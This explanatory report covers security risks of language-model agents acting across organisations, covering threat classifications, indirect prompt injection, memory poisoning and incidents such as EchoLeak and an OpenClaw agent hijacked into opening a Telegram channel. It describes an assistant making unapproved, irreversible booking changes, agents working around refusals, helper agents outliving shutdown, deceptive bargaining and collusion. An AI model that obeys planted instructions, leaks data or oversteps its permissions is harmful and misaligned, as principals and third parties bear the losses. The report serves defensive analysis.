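# Security risks of autonomous language-model agents that act across organisational boundaries

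## What is an autonomous agent, and when does it cross an organisational boundary?

An autonomous agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop and acts on the model's output. The model only reads and produces text, but the surrounding software lets it search a database, send a message, edit a file or place an order. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork. Some of this work reaches someone else's systems, and from that point no single organisation can see or control everything that happens.

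### The loop and its parts

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop of three steps. The agent plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, and observes the result. It then repeats the loop, revising the plan if it failed. Chess engines and self-driving cars also run in loops, but each does one kind of job, whereas an agent based on a language model can take on almost any task that someone can describe in words.

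An agent runs in a loop, exchanging text between a model and the software that runs the loop, called the harness. The harness gives the model a document containing the task and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of them. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the document and sends the whole document back to the model, which writes its next request. *Agentic AI and Security*, a 2025 article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, traces the main weakness of agents to the model having no rigorous way to separate instructions from data in this growing document. An outsider who can put text in front of an agent may therefore be able to steer it, which is the basis of indirect prompt injection.

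Tools are the functions that the harness can run for the model. Memory is whatever the harness stores and later feeds back to the model, such as notes from an earlier session. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a right to use a system, and without them most of an agent's requests would have no effect outside its own machine. The harness may also ask a human before it carries out certain actions. When people call one agent more autonomous than another, they mostly mean that its harness asks less often.

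### One purchase order

Suppose a hospital group is running short of surgical gloves. A procurement officer tells the group's agent to reorder 400 boxes within a spending limit. The supplier has its own agent to handle quotes and orders, and both sides use an outside payment service.

| Step | Where control lies | What changes for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's agent checks stock and budget | Hospital | Nothing. The hospital sets the rules, keeps the logs and can withdraw access |
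| It asks the supplier's agent for a quote | Passes to the supplier | The hospital cannot recall the message or watch how the supplier's agent handles it |
| The supplier's agent sends a quote | Returns to the hospital | Text that the hospital did not write enters the document its agent works from |
| The hospital's agent accepts | Passes to the supplier | The hospital has made a commitment that it cannot cancel alone |
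| It instructs the payment service | Passes to the payment service | Another company checks the credential and moves the money under its own rules |
| The supplier's agent books a carrier | Passes from supplier to carrier | A firm the hospital has never dealt with now holds its delivery details |

Each handover crosses an organisational boundary, the point beyond which one organisation can no longer set rules, read logs or revoke access on its own. An organisation here need not be a separate legal entity. Reid and colleagues count a division or even a team if it has its own governing authority. They also stress that crossings are hard to reverse. Once an agent has made a binding commitment or handed over data, its owner needs the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or a court to undo either, and all of these work at human speed.

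Two open protocols cover much of the technical side of such an order. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data through a program called an MCP server, which offers functions to run and documents to read. The hospital's agent could use one to reach its stock database. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists the four things A2A standardises: an agent card, which describes an agent and how to reach it; a task; a message; and an artifact, which is whatever the task produced. The remote agent stays opaque, so the hospital's side would receive a card, a task number and a series of status changes but would not see the supplier's model, memory or tools.

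Both protocols leave the hard decisions to the parties that use them. According to its specification, the Model Context Protocol cannot itself enforce its security principles, such as the requirement that users consent before a tool runs, so whoever builds the application must enforce them. Ghumare points out that A2A has no standard registry for looking up agents, no agreed meaning for the skills that a card advertises, and no settlement of payments. A card can carry a cryptographic signature, which shows that nobody has altered it since the holder of the key signed it, but the hospital must still decide whether to buy gloves from the organisation behind that key. A2A's guidance for companies makes each agent responsible for checking permissions, so the supplier's agent must do this before it accesses the databases behind it.

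### Who may do what

Several older security terms apply to the order. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, here the hospital group. Authentication establishes who is making a request, as when the payment service checks a credential to verify that it is dealing with the hospital's agent. Authorisation determines what that agent may do, such as whether it may spend this much with this supplier. A thief with a stolen token can pass authentication, and a correctly identified agent may still have no right to place the order. Delegation occurs when a principal passes some of its authority to an agent, or one agent passes it to another. It makes these checks harder because an outsider then has to judge a whole chain.

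Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. The glove-ordering agent needs to read stock levels but not change them. A read-only token limits the damage if someone tricks the agent.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. It is often a container, which lets the operator decide which files and network addresses the program can reach. The isolation is less effective if the operator decides poorly. *Agentic AI and Security* gives the example of a container that holds a file of credentials and allows web browsing, in which a hostile web page could still trick the agent into leaking the credentials.

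### The confused deputy

A system can produce the wrong result even when every permission check succeeds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. The engineers wanted it to collect statistics on how people used the programming language, so they gave it permission to write files in that directory. Users of the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory, and one user supplied the name of the billing file. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had permission to write there and allowed it, and the debugging output destroyed the billing records.

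Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the company that had licensed it, with no way to specify which authority to use for which file. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the licence. Banning writes to the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people with good reason to write there. The engineers added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, the company gives it another for the statistics file, and the compiler never needs to apply the company's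 authority to a file name that a user typed.

An agent is in the compiler's position whenever it reads one party's text while holding another party's credentials. For example, the supplier's quote might contain a line asking for payment into a new bank account. The hospital's agent can make that payment, even though the supplier has no power over the hospital's money. If the agent complies, the payment service receives a valid request from an authorised source. Reid and colleagues describe a version between agents, in which an agent without a permission persuades one that has it, and the second agent assumes the request is authorised.

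Language models make Hardy's problem worse in one respect, because a model receives the officer's instruction, the supplier's quote and the output of every tool as one run of text. The compiler received the file name as a separate input, so an engineer could in principle attach the right authority to it.

### Three governance settings

An organisation's options for dealing with such failures depend on which rules bind the agents involved. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

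Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. For example, a company whose help-desk agents pass tickets to one another can inspect, restrict or switch off any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. A contract or a platform's terms set out obligations, liability and how disputes are handled, and shared systems provide message formats and identities. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite involving two national regulators because a common framework covers both. Each participant governs its own agents and depends on the framework for everything else.

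Open environments have no common authority, and agents meet unknown counterparties over public infrastructure. According to Reid and colleagues, it is safest to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it first appears. A company that operates in such an environment can either restrict its agent's tools and tasks until little can go wrong, or keep a more capable agent and have it deal only with others that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option needs identity registers and reputation systems, which were still largely immature in 2026.

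The glove order falls under federated governance if the hospital and the supplier have a standing agreement that covers their agents. It takes place in an open environment if the hospital's agent found the supplier through a web search and no shared rules govern the exchange. The software could be identical in both cases. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), which commissioned the study, writes in its summary of the same title that the available controls depend on how much governance the agents share, regardless of their architecture, task or scale.

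Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a setting through its own deployment decisions, but their warning about customer portals suggests that this is only partly true. A company may build a service agent for human customers and class it as internal. If a customer then uses an AI browser to talk to the service agent, an agent that the company does not govern joins the system without any decision by the company.

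### Deployment in 2026

Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2026 most business agents either worked inside one company or dealt with outsiders under tight limits. They base this on conversations with a selected group of people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and give no counts. The internal agents were mostly assistants for coding, research and scheduling, whose output a person could review or, for code, a program could test. The outward-facing agents turned submitted documents into structured data or answered customer queries from a handbook, and refused when they found no relevant source. When several agents were involved, one typically sent the query and its full context to a specialist agent, so there was little back-and-forth that could go wrong.

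Deliberate connections between agents were rare. Coding tools started worker agents to handle parts of a job, but Reid and colleagues had yet to see an organisation link agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. The closest cases between companies still had people on one side. Agents from the firm Pactum negotiate within set parameters with people representing Walmart's suppliers. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for operators such as DHL, mostly with people at the carriers.

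These findings understate how often agents cross a boundary, because an agent can cross one without interacting with another agent. A coding assistant that serves only a company's own staff may call outside services that nobody at the company has vetted. Agents may also have written the tools it finds. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

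The connecting software has spread quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP development kits, a fourfold increase during the year. In August, Ghumare counted more than 150 organisations supporting A2A. Neither figure measures how many agents operate between companies, because one developer's automated builds can download a kit many times, and a firm can support a protocol without exposing any agents to outsiders.

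Payments offer firmer evidence of live use. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets some bank customers authorise an agent to complete purchases. The merchant, its bank and the customer's bank can all recognise that an agent made the transaction. Visa and Stripe introduced comparable services over the same period.

Consumers have adopted agents faster than companies have. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, lets individuals run agents that check in for flights, manage accounts and work through customer-service systems on the open web. These individuals don't need approval from a risk department. Reid and colleagues report that consumer agents have begun to use services that companies built for their customers.

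## What do agents change compared with predictable automation, and which threats follow?

Companies automated purchasing long before language models existed. The hospital group in the glove order could have used a script that runs six steps every night: read the stock count, compare it with a minimum, look up the contracted supplier, fill in an order form, send the form and file the confirmation. Such a script is closed automation, meaning software whose steps, inputs and systems are all fixed in advance. It cannot cope with a supplier that has run out of gloves, but it gives the people who defend the hospital's network several things to rely on, most of which they lose when an agent replaces it.

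### What a defender can assume about a script

A security engineer can read the script and list everything it will do. If it contacts only one supplier's address, a connection to any other address is a reason to raise an alarm. The inputs are just as predictable. A stock count is a whole number, so the script can reject anything else.

Predictable automation keeps code and data apart. A script copies a supplier's name from a field without acting on what the words mean. This separation sometimes fails. In SQL injection, text that someone types into a web form reaches a database as part of a command, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

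The script also exchanges messages with known partners, because a person chose the supplier and agreed a message format months earlier. Its failures tend to be repeatable, so an engineer can reproduce a fault with the same input, change the code and rerun the test to confirm the repair.

These assumptions did not always hold, even for closed automation. The Tymshare compiler destroyed the company's billing records, but engineers could trace the accident to one permission and one file name.

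According to Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) in *LLM agents security duality*, agents relied on predefined rules until after 2020, when language models began to learn tasks from a few examples, retrieve documents and use tools. They argue that older defences can fail when an agent keeps its context over many steps, because a small early compromise can grow until it spoils the whole run.

### What planning and persistence break

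An agent that plans chooses its steps as it works, so nobody can list them beforehand. If the usual supplier has no gloves, a hospital's agent might search for another, split the order, ask a sister hospital for spare boxes or accept a later delivery. Any of these could be what the procurement officer wanted. Reid and colleagues use the term specification-execution gap for the difference between what a principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it while running. They warn that agents may interpret a task in ways that no human employee would, especially when the instruction is incomplete. Alarms are hard to design for such agents because one that reacts to every unfamiliar action would go off constantly, and one that reacts only to forbidden actions would miss any harmful action that nobody had thought to forbid.

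Failures also become harder to reproduce, because small changes in wording can change what a model does. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave later than it would be for a script. Copies of an agent also share its weaknesses, so if a company starts many instances from one specification, a single flaw appears in all of them at once. Reid and colleagues see no parallel to this in a workforce of people who think independently. They also cite evidence that different models make the same mistakes. In an evaluation of over 350 language models, two models that both got an answer wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

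Agents also remove the boundary between code and data, because a model receives its instructions and outside text in one document. Xu and colleagues call this instruction boundary collapse. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists the usual countermeasures: detecting attack text, training models to prioritise instructions, and marking which text is data. All of them try to add a distinction that the technology inherently lacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency's David C concluded that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

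A persistent agent keeps memory, credentials and running tasks from one session to the next, and each of these lengthens its exposure. A thief can use a token that works around the clock for 144 times as long each day as one that works for ten minutes a night. False information that an agent stores as a note can affect its decisions weeks later. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) lists this attack as memory poisoning. Tasks can also keep running after people have lost interest in them. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which somebody shuts down a supervising agent but the helper agents it started keep running unmonitored.

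An agent tends to look for another way to reach its goal when one is blocked, and this persistence makes a refusal less likely to end the attempt. When a server rejects a nightly script's request, the script stops and records an error, whereas an agent uses the rejection to plan its next action. If each alternative route independently had a 2% chance of getting past a control, an agent that tried fifty routes would have about a 64% chance of getting past it at least once. Real routes are rarely independent, and one well-placed control may block them all, but a control that was strong enough for scripts that stop when rejected may still be too weak for agents.

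According to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), ABC News reported in August that an AI assistant in Australia had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. ASD linked the incident to its guidance for organisations, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), and to the risk that agents find shortcuts or loopholes that technically achieve an objective.

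### What goes missing between organisations

The waiting list belonged to the gym. If the assistant and the booking system had belonged to one company, an administrator could have read both logs, restored the customer's place and withdrawn the assistant's access. When an agent acts across organisations, no single administrator has the authority to do all of this.

*Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes how much existing security depends on a single authority. Analysts listing threats usually assume a stable set of components, but agents from different owners may form a team for one task and add members partway through. Monitoring tools rely on one overseer being able to log or replay every message, but legal and privacy rules forbid companies from pooling their logs wholesale, so each company sees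 only its own part of the exchange.

Even when two organisations agree on a message format, they may understand its fields differently. Reid and colleagues give the example of fields labelled "deadline" or "authorised". The hospital's agent might treat a deadline as the day the gloves arrive, while the supplier's agent treats it as the day they leave the warehouse. Both agents then act correctly on their own reading, and neither reports an error.

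### Counting the routes

The nightly script has six steps and one path through them. An agent that plans its own path, choosing any of 12 tools at each of six steps, has 12^6 = 2,985,984 possible sequences. Testing one per second would take almost 35 days. This count also leaves out what the agent writes in each request, so sending an email is a single choice whatever the message says and whoever receives it.

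The count measures how many sequences a tester would have to cover, not how likely harm is. Most of the sequences are harmless or pointless, such as checking the stock six times in a row, and a model does not pick its tools at random. Permissions also apply in every sequence. If the hospital requires human approval for payments, that rule covers all 1,214,423 sequences that include the payment tool. Cutting the agent's tools from 12 to 4 reduces the total to 4,096, which is a good argument for least privilege.

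Rules about single actions miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Suppose one of the 12 tools reads patient records, another sends messages outside the hospital, and the agent has permission to use both. In 248,117 of the sequences, about 8%, the agent reads a record at some point before it sends a message. Nearly all of these may be harmless, but a check that examines one step at a time could not distinguish them from a data leak. To do that, the defender needs to know what the message contained and where that content came from.

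### Channels gained at run time

The calculation also assumes that the list of tools stays fixed, but an agent may acquire more while it is running. A thirteenth tool would raise the total to 4,826,809. Reid and colleagues call acquiring tools in this way dynamic substrate extension, where the substrate is whatever medium connects agents, such as a network, a protocol or a shared file system.

An agent can start using a new channel without any change to its permissions, because a general permission can already include that channel. An agent that may browse the web can follow a supplier's link to a service that the hospital has never examined. An agent that may install tools can find a product-comparison service in a public directory and connect to it. A counterparty agent might suggest moving the conversation to a different protocol. If the agent may write and run code, that single tool can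 perform an unlimited number of functions, so counting the possible sequences of tool calls is of little use.

Zenity Labs, a security research group, demonstrated a hostile version with OpenClaw, the consumer agent framework. Reid and colleagues recount that the researchers used hidden instructions to make an agent set up a new chat connection that its owner had not arranged. From then on, the agent accepted and answered messages from a Telegram bot that the researchers controlled.

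Agents also create communication channels when no attacker is involved. In AI Village, an experiment that the organisation Sage has run for over a year, agents share an environment and keep persistent memory. When their operators asked them to interact with agents elsewhere, they created a public code repository as a contact point, published files that let other software discover it, and registered themselves in directories of agents. A company whose agent did the same would have a public channel to that agent that it had not planned.

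Reid and colleagues use the term substrate escape for cases where someone induces an agent to leave the channels its organisation governs. The hospital's agent might begin under a contract with a known supplier and end up dealing with strangers under no shared rules, while the contract still applies to any work within its scope. A list of permitted destinations limits this spread if software outside the model enforces it. An instruction to use only approved channels is weaker protection because the model reads it in the same document as the message proposing a new channel.

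### Six classes of threat

Six classes of threat follow from these properties. They overlap, because one incident can begin in one class and continue in another.

| Threat class | Properties behind it | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking by outside text | Planning from text that other parties wrote; persistence over time, if the text enters memory | Code stays apart from data |
| Spread between organisations | Action across organisations; persistence over time | Inputs and partners are familiar |
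| False or excessive authority | Action across organisations; persistence over time, if credentials outlast the task | Partners are familiar |
| Conflicts of interest | Planning; action across organisations | Steps and partners are familiar |
| Intrusions nobody ordered | Planning; persistence in pursuit of a goal; channels gained at run time | Steps are fixed, and a refusal ends the attempt |
| Attacks run with agents | Planning and both kinds of persistence, in an attacker's hands | None about the victim's own software |

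Only some of these threats require an attacker. Two negotiating agents can harm a third party while each does what its owner asked, and an agent can break into a system without anyone ordering it to. Other threats come from attackers who use agents, and their victims need not use agents at all. A hospital that runs only nightly scripts is still exposed to these attacks.

### Four published classifications

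Other researchers categorise the threats differently, partly because they set out to catalogue different things. Ko and colleagues consider only agents with different owners. In their position paper, they support seven challenges with plausible attack scenarios and proposed metrics, and urge developers to hold off large-scale deployment until all seven are solved. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents ten categories for people who build and defend applications. OWASP is a non-profit project that publishes software security guidance, and hundreds of experts contributed to the list.

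Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, review 197 works on multi-agent systems. They trace each attack from the attacker's starting position, through the exchanges between agents, to the resulting security failure, and sort these failures into seven risks. They also identify eight recurring attack paths, and a single attack may combine several. Reid and colleagues catalogue failures that need at least two agents and treat single-agent failures as background.

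| Threat class | Ko and colleagues | Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking by outside text | Background only | Goal hijack; tool misuse; unexpected code execution; memory and context poisoning | Trajectory and goal integrity failure | Substrate escape |
| Spread between organisations | Unvetted dynamic grouping | Supply chain vulnerabilities; cascading failures | Containment failure | Cascading infection; cascading reliability failures |
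| False or excessive authority | Missing identity authority, discussed under conflicting incentives | Identity and privilege abuse; insecure inter-agent communication | Transitive authorisation failure | Confused deputy; unsanctioned transactions; one agent posing as many |
| Conflicts of interest | Collusion control; conflicting incentives and goals | No category | Loss of independence; collective-decision integrity failure | Deceptive bargaining; algorithmic collusion |
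| Intrusions nobody ordered | No category | Rogue agents | No category | Rogue replication is the nearest |
| Attacks run with agents | No category | No category | No category | No category |

Spread and authority appear in all four classifications. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the classifications were independent, because the later ones draw on earlier ones. Yang and colleagues compare their scheme with those of Ko and Reid, and Reid and colleagues cite the OWASP list. The agreement still shows that people working on quite different problems found these classes useful.

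The bottom row is empty because all four schemes describe how systems of agents fail, and an attacker's agent that breaks into a hospital has worked as the attacker intended. Surveys with a wider scope do cover attackers' use of agents. Xu and colleagues give half of their review to the use of agents in cybersecurity, by both attackers and defenders, and Chhabra and colleagues have a category for autonomous cyber-exploitation.

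OWASP has no category for conflicts of interest, probably because its audience is people securing a single application. They can treat the other side's agent as another untrusted input, but this ignores the bargaining between agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say their ten risks are not theoretical, and their announcement gives examples for six of them, including the "Replit meltdown" for rogue agents. It gives none for insecure inter-agent communication or cascading failures, so the claim is better supported for single agents than for connected ones. The missing examples may only reflect how few organisations had linked their agents by the end of 2025.

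Several published categories have no row of their own in the table. Some name a harm that can arise from more than one class. Ko et al. and Yang et al. both treat loss of confidentiality separately. In Ko et al.'s example, a contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in a department, asks its personnel agent who earns the most there, and combines the two permitted answers to learn that person's salary. Hijacking, excessive authority or an opponent's patient questioning could all lead to such a leak. Yang et al. also list loss of availability, as when one agent's blocking behaviour spreads to others, though they found little direct evidence for it beyond a single study.

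In what OWASP calls human-agent trust exploitation, people approve a harmful action because the agent explained it persuasively. This could occur in any of the classes, and it weakens human approval as a control against many of them. Ko and colleagues also worry that agents could retrain one another across organisations and drift towards a distorted goal. This would require shared learning, which goes beyond storing notes.

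Miscoordination is a more serious omission. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from agents misunderstanding one another, ignoring part of a message or failing to ask for clarification. They give the example of a booking agent that assumes a contractor is an executive and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The company has paid for the wrong ticket, but the error falls outside most definitions of a security threat because there is no attacker and nobody exceeds a permission. In open environments, they add, an agent can no longer tell an honest misunderstanding from hostile behaviour, so a defender may have to investigate both in the same way.

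### Are these old problems at greater speed?

A security engineer might reply that none of this is new and that agents need the familiar controls, applied faster. Confused deputies date from the 1980s or earlier, poisoned software updates have spread through supply chains for years, and every large organisation has had an employee who broke the rules to get a job done. Reid and colleagues accept much of this, and advise extending existing practices to agents instead of inventing replacements. Organisations already limit each role's permissions, stop one person from both initiating and approving a payment, keep audit trails and investigate their suppliers.

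The objection's strength depends largely on whether the old remedy still works, which varies between the classes. The objection fits false or excessive authority best. Narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and separate approval all work on agents because software outside the model can enforce them. Agents from different organisations still lack a widely trusted issuer of identities, but websites once had a similar gap. Reid and colleagues credit Let's Encrypt, a free and automated certificate service, with closing it for secure web connections.

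Existing defences also work fairly well against attacks run with agents. An attacker's agent looks for the same weak passwords and unpatched software as a human attacker, and patching stops both. Xu and colleagues trace the automation of such attacks to the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which programs found and exploited flaws without human help. The difference is that agents let one attacker pursue more targets.

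Spread between organisations resembles computer worms and supply-chain attacks, and some of the remedies carry over, such as signing tools so that users can verify who published them. Tracing carries over less well. Conventional software can label a piece of data and follow it through each stage of processing. Ko and colleagues argue that a language model mixes its inputs internally, so the label is lost. Software around the model can still label whole messages, but it cannot easily tell which sentence of an incoming message led to which action.

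Human markets also have conflicts of interest, and each of the strategic failures that Reid and colleagues describe has a long-studied counterpart there. But agents are harder to deter. A purchasing manager who deceives a supplier can lose their job, whereas an agent has no job to lose and may return the next day under a new identity. The agent's principal can still face a lawsuit, but only if someone can connect the agent to it.

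The objection correctly identifies the cause of hijacking by outside text, and the NCSC itself describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". But the objection's remedy fails, because neither Hardy's capabilities nor the fix for SQL injection works inside such a model. Defenders therefore have to limit what a confused agent can do.

The objection is weakest for intrusions that nobody ordered. The closest comparison is an overzealous employee, but employees learn many unwritten rules about what their employer would never want. Reid and colleagues note that an agent does not automatically know an organisation's standards of conduct, may struggle to balance them against its other instructions even when it knows them, and faces no real consequences for breaking them. Closed automation is also a poor comparison. A faulty script can flood another company's server with requests,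 but it will not read the server's refusal and work out a way around it.

Greater speed also becomes a difference in kind when agents act faster than people can supervise them. If an agent takes an action every ten seconds and a reviewer needs two minutes to check one, the company would need twelve reviewers for each agent to check every action. In practice it will check a sample, approve most requests unread, or replace the reviewers with automatic limits. Reid and colleagues expect oversight to move towards such limits for this reason.

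The Five Eyes agencies conclude, in guidance published with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), that the risks of agents extend beyond those of traditional software. The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Their reason is that excessive privileges, unexpected behaviour, dependencies between components and gaps in accountability can interact. As agents gain authority, the combination becomes "increasingly difficult to predict, observe, and contain", according to the guidance's conclusion as quoted by ASIS International. The agencies' experience gives this judgement weight, but it is not a measurement of the risk.

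Few measurements can show whether these threats are new. Yang and colleagues distinguish failures that a group of agents inherits from its members, those that interaction makes worse, those that appear only in combination, and those, such as collusion, that have no meaning for a single agent. Only the inherited failures would be entirely old problems. Of the 44 evaluations they audited, 21 tested attacks that could also work on a single agent, but only six of those ran the single-agent comparison. The other 15 show that an attack succeeds against a group, but not that the group made it worse. Thirty-six evaluations, including some of those 21, covered effects with no single-agent equivalent, and 12 of the 36 varied the relationship between the agents to see whether it mattered.

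Evidence about organisational boundaries is even more limited. In 42 of the 44 evaluations, the set of agents stayed fixed, and in the other two, a single administrator controlled any agents that joined. None tested what happens when an unknown party's agent joins partway through a task.

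## How can text from outside take control of an organisation's agent?

Anyone who can send an organisation an email, a quote or a bug report can get text into its agent's input. In an indirect prompt injection, part of that text is an instruction, and the agent follows it as if it came from the agent's principal. The outsider needs no password, because the agent already holds the credentials and uses them on the outsider's behalf.

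### Why instructions and data run together

A language model receives its instructions and outside text in one document, but the harness marks where the developer's rules end, where the principal's request begins and which passages came from a tool. Some developers also train their models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", which puts the rules and the request ahead of anything in a tool result. The model learns this ordering from examples and can fail on text unlike them. The agent has to use tool results to choose its next action, so nothing in the computation stops a sentence in a tool result from changing that action.

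Ordinary business documents also contain legitimate instructions. A supplier's quote may tell the buyer to put an order number on the delivery form, and a coding agent fixing a bug must act on what the bug report describes. An agent that ignored every instruction in outside text could do little of this work, so it has to judge each one. A request for payment into a new account reads the same whether it comes from a supplier that has changed banks or from a thief, so even a model that understands the request perfectly cannot tell from the words alone who wrote it.

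Attackers exploit the labels directly. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public contest in which people attacked 13 models, and sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful was to imitate the model's own reasoning. Imitating the markers that separate parts of the document also worked comparatively well against the GPT and Claude models. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, appeared in 63 almost identical submissions, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A weakness this widespread probably comes from how developers in general train models to follow instructions, rather than from one company's mistake.

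### From planted text to a loss

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible attack on OpenClaw. A developer gives the agent access to a software project and asks it to summarise recent issues, which are problem reports that outsiders can file. One of the issues contains instructions hidden by an attacker. The agent retrieves that issue as part of its task, and the instructions tell it to read a file of cloud credentials, send the contents to an outside server and delete the project's history. The agent runs with the developer's own access to files, commands and the network, so it has permission for every step. Afterwards the log contains a series of ordinary tool calls.

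This scenario is invented, but Chen and colleagues also cite audits from April to September 2025 that found exploitable weaknesses in at least eight widely used coding agents. A payment request hidden in a supplier's quote would make the hospital's agent a confused deputy in the same way.

Data can leak only when an agent has three things together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, uses the practitioners' name for this combination, the "lethal trifecta". An email assistant normally has all three, since it can search the whole inbox, reads messages from strangers and can send mail. Removing any one of them prevents the leak. External communication is easy to overlook because an agent can send data out without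 sending a message. When it requests a web page, the address can carry data to whoever runs the site.

The trifecta describes theft of data, but an attacker who wants money or disruption can succeed with less. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. One target was a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. The agent only had to accept outside text and be able to change prices and orders; it did not have to leak any secrets.

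The owner may not notice such an attack. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent email. Text inside a marketing message leads the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. A list of the agent's tool calls would show the change, but Dziemian and colleagues doubt that people can inspect these long, complicated logs effectively.

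### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. It could search whatever the employee could open, including email, Teams chats and files in OneDrive and SharePoint. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract material from these sources by sending the employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

In EchoLeak, Copilot searched the employee's mailbox itself, so when the employee asked about a related subject, it could retrieve the attacker's email along with genuine documents, even if the employee had never opened the email or clicked on anything. Instructions in the email told Copilot to find sensitive information in the other material and put it in the web address of an image. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information outside the organisation. *GPT-6 Sol Scores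 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak as data theft with "zero user interaction". That is true of the email, although the employee did have to use Copilot in the normal way.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim Security published the details in June 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The company said it knew of no customer who had been attacked. Customers could not have fixed the flaw themselves, because Microsoft ran the assistant, the filter that should have caught the message and the page that displayed the answer. The fix blocked this method of attack, but a model still had to read strangers' email alongside confidential files.

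### Text that takes effect later

In memory poisoning, planted text leaves a false note in an agent's memory that causes harm in a later session. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Taming OpenClaw* by implanting an invented policy rule in an OpenClaw agent's long-term memory. In later sessions, the agent cited the rule and refused harmless requests.

A refusal is a mild result, but a thief could use the same mechanism. Suppose a forged quote leads the hospital's agent to note that its glove supplier has changed banks. The session ends and somebody deletes the quote, but the note remains. Three weeks later the procurement officer orders more gloves, and the agent follows the note and pays the thief's account.

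This kind of attack is harder to trace than one that takes effect immediately. The harness could label the quote as outside text while the agent was reading it, but the note looks like the agent's own work unless the harness also stores its provenance (where it came from). An investigator who examines the session in which the payment went out will find no hostile text. The Frontier Model Forum adds that an attacker may alter a memory gradually, which makes the change in behaviour difficult to detect. Deng and colleagues' case study shows that the attack is possible on OpenClaw, but not how often it would work.

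The Telegram connection that Zenity Labs got an OpenClaw agent to set up gives an attacker more control than a false note does. Someone who plants a document has to write it in advance and cannot see how the agent responds. Over a chat link, the attacker can ask what the agent has access to and choose the next instruction based on the answer. Deleting the original document does not close the connection, so the owner has to find and remove it, and may not know it exists. The attack depended on the agent being able to add a connection without its owner's approval.

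### How often attacks succeed

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the contest with several AI developers and with British and American government institutes. In a few weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so these rates are out of date, but the contest shows how much a success rate depends on the test.

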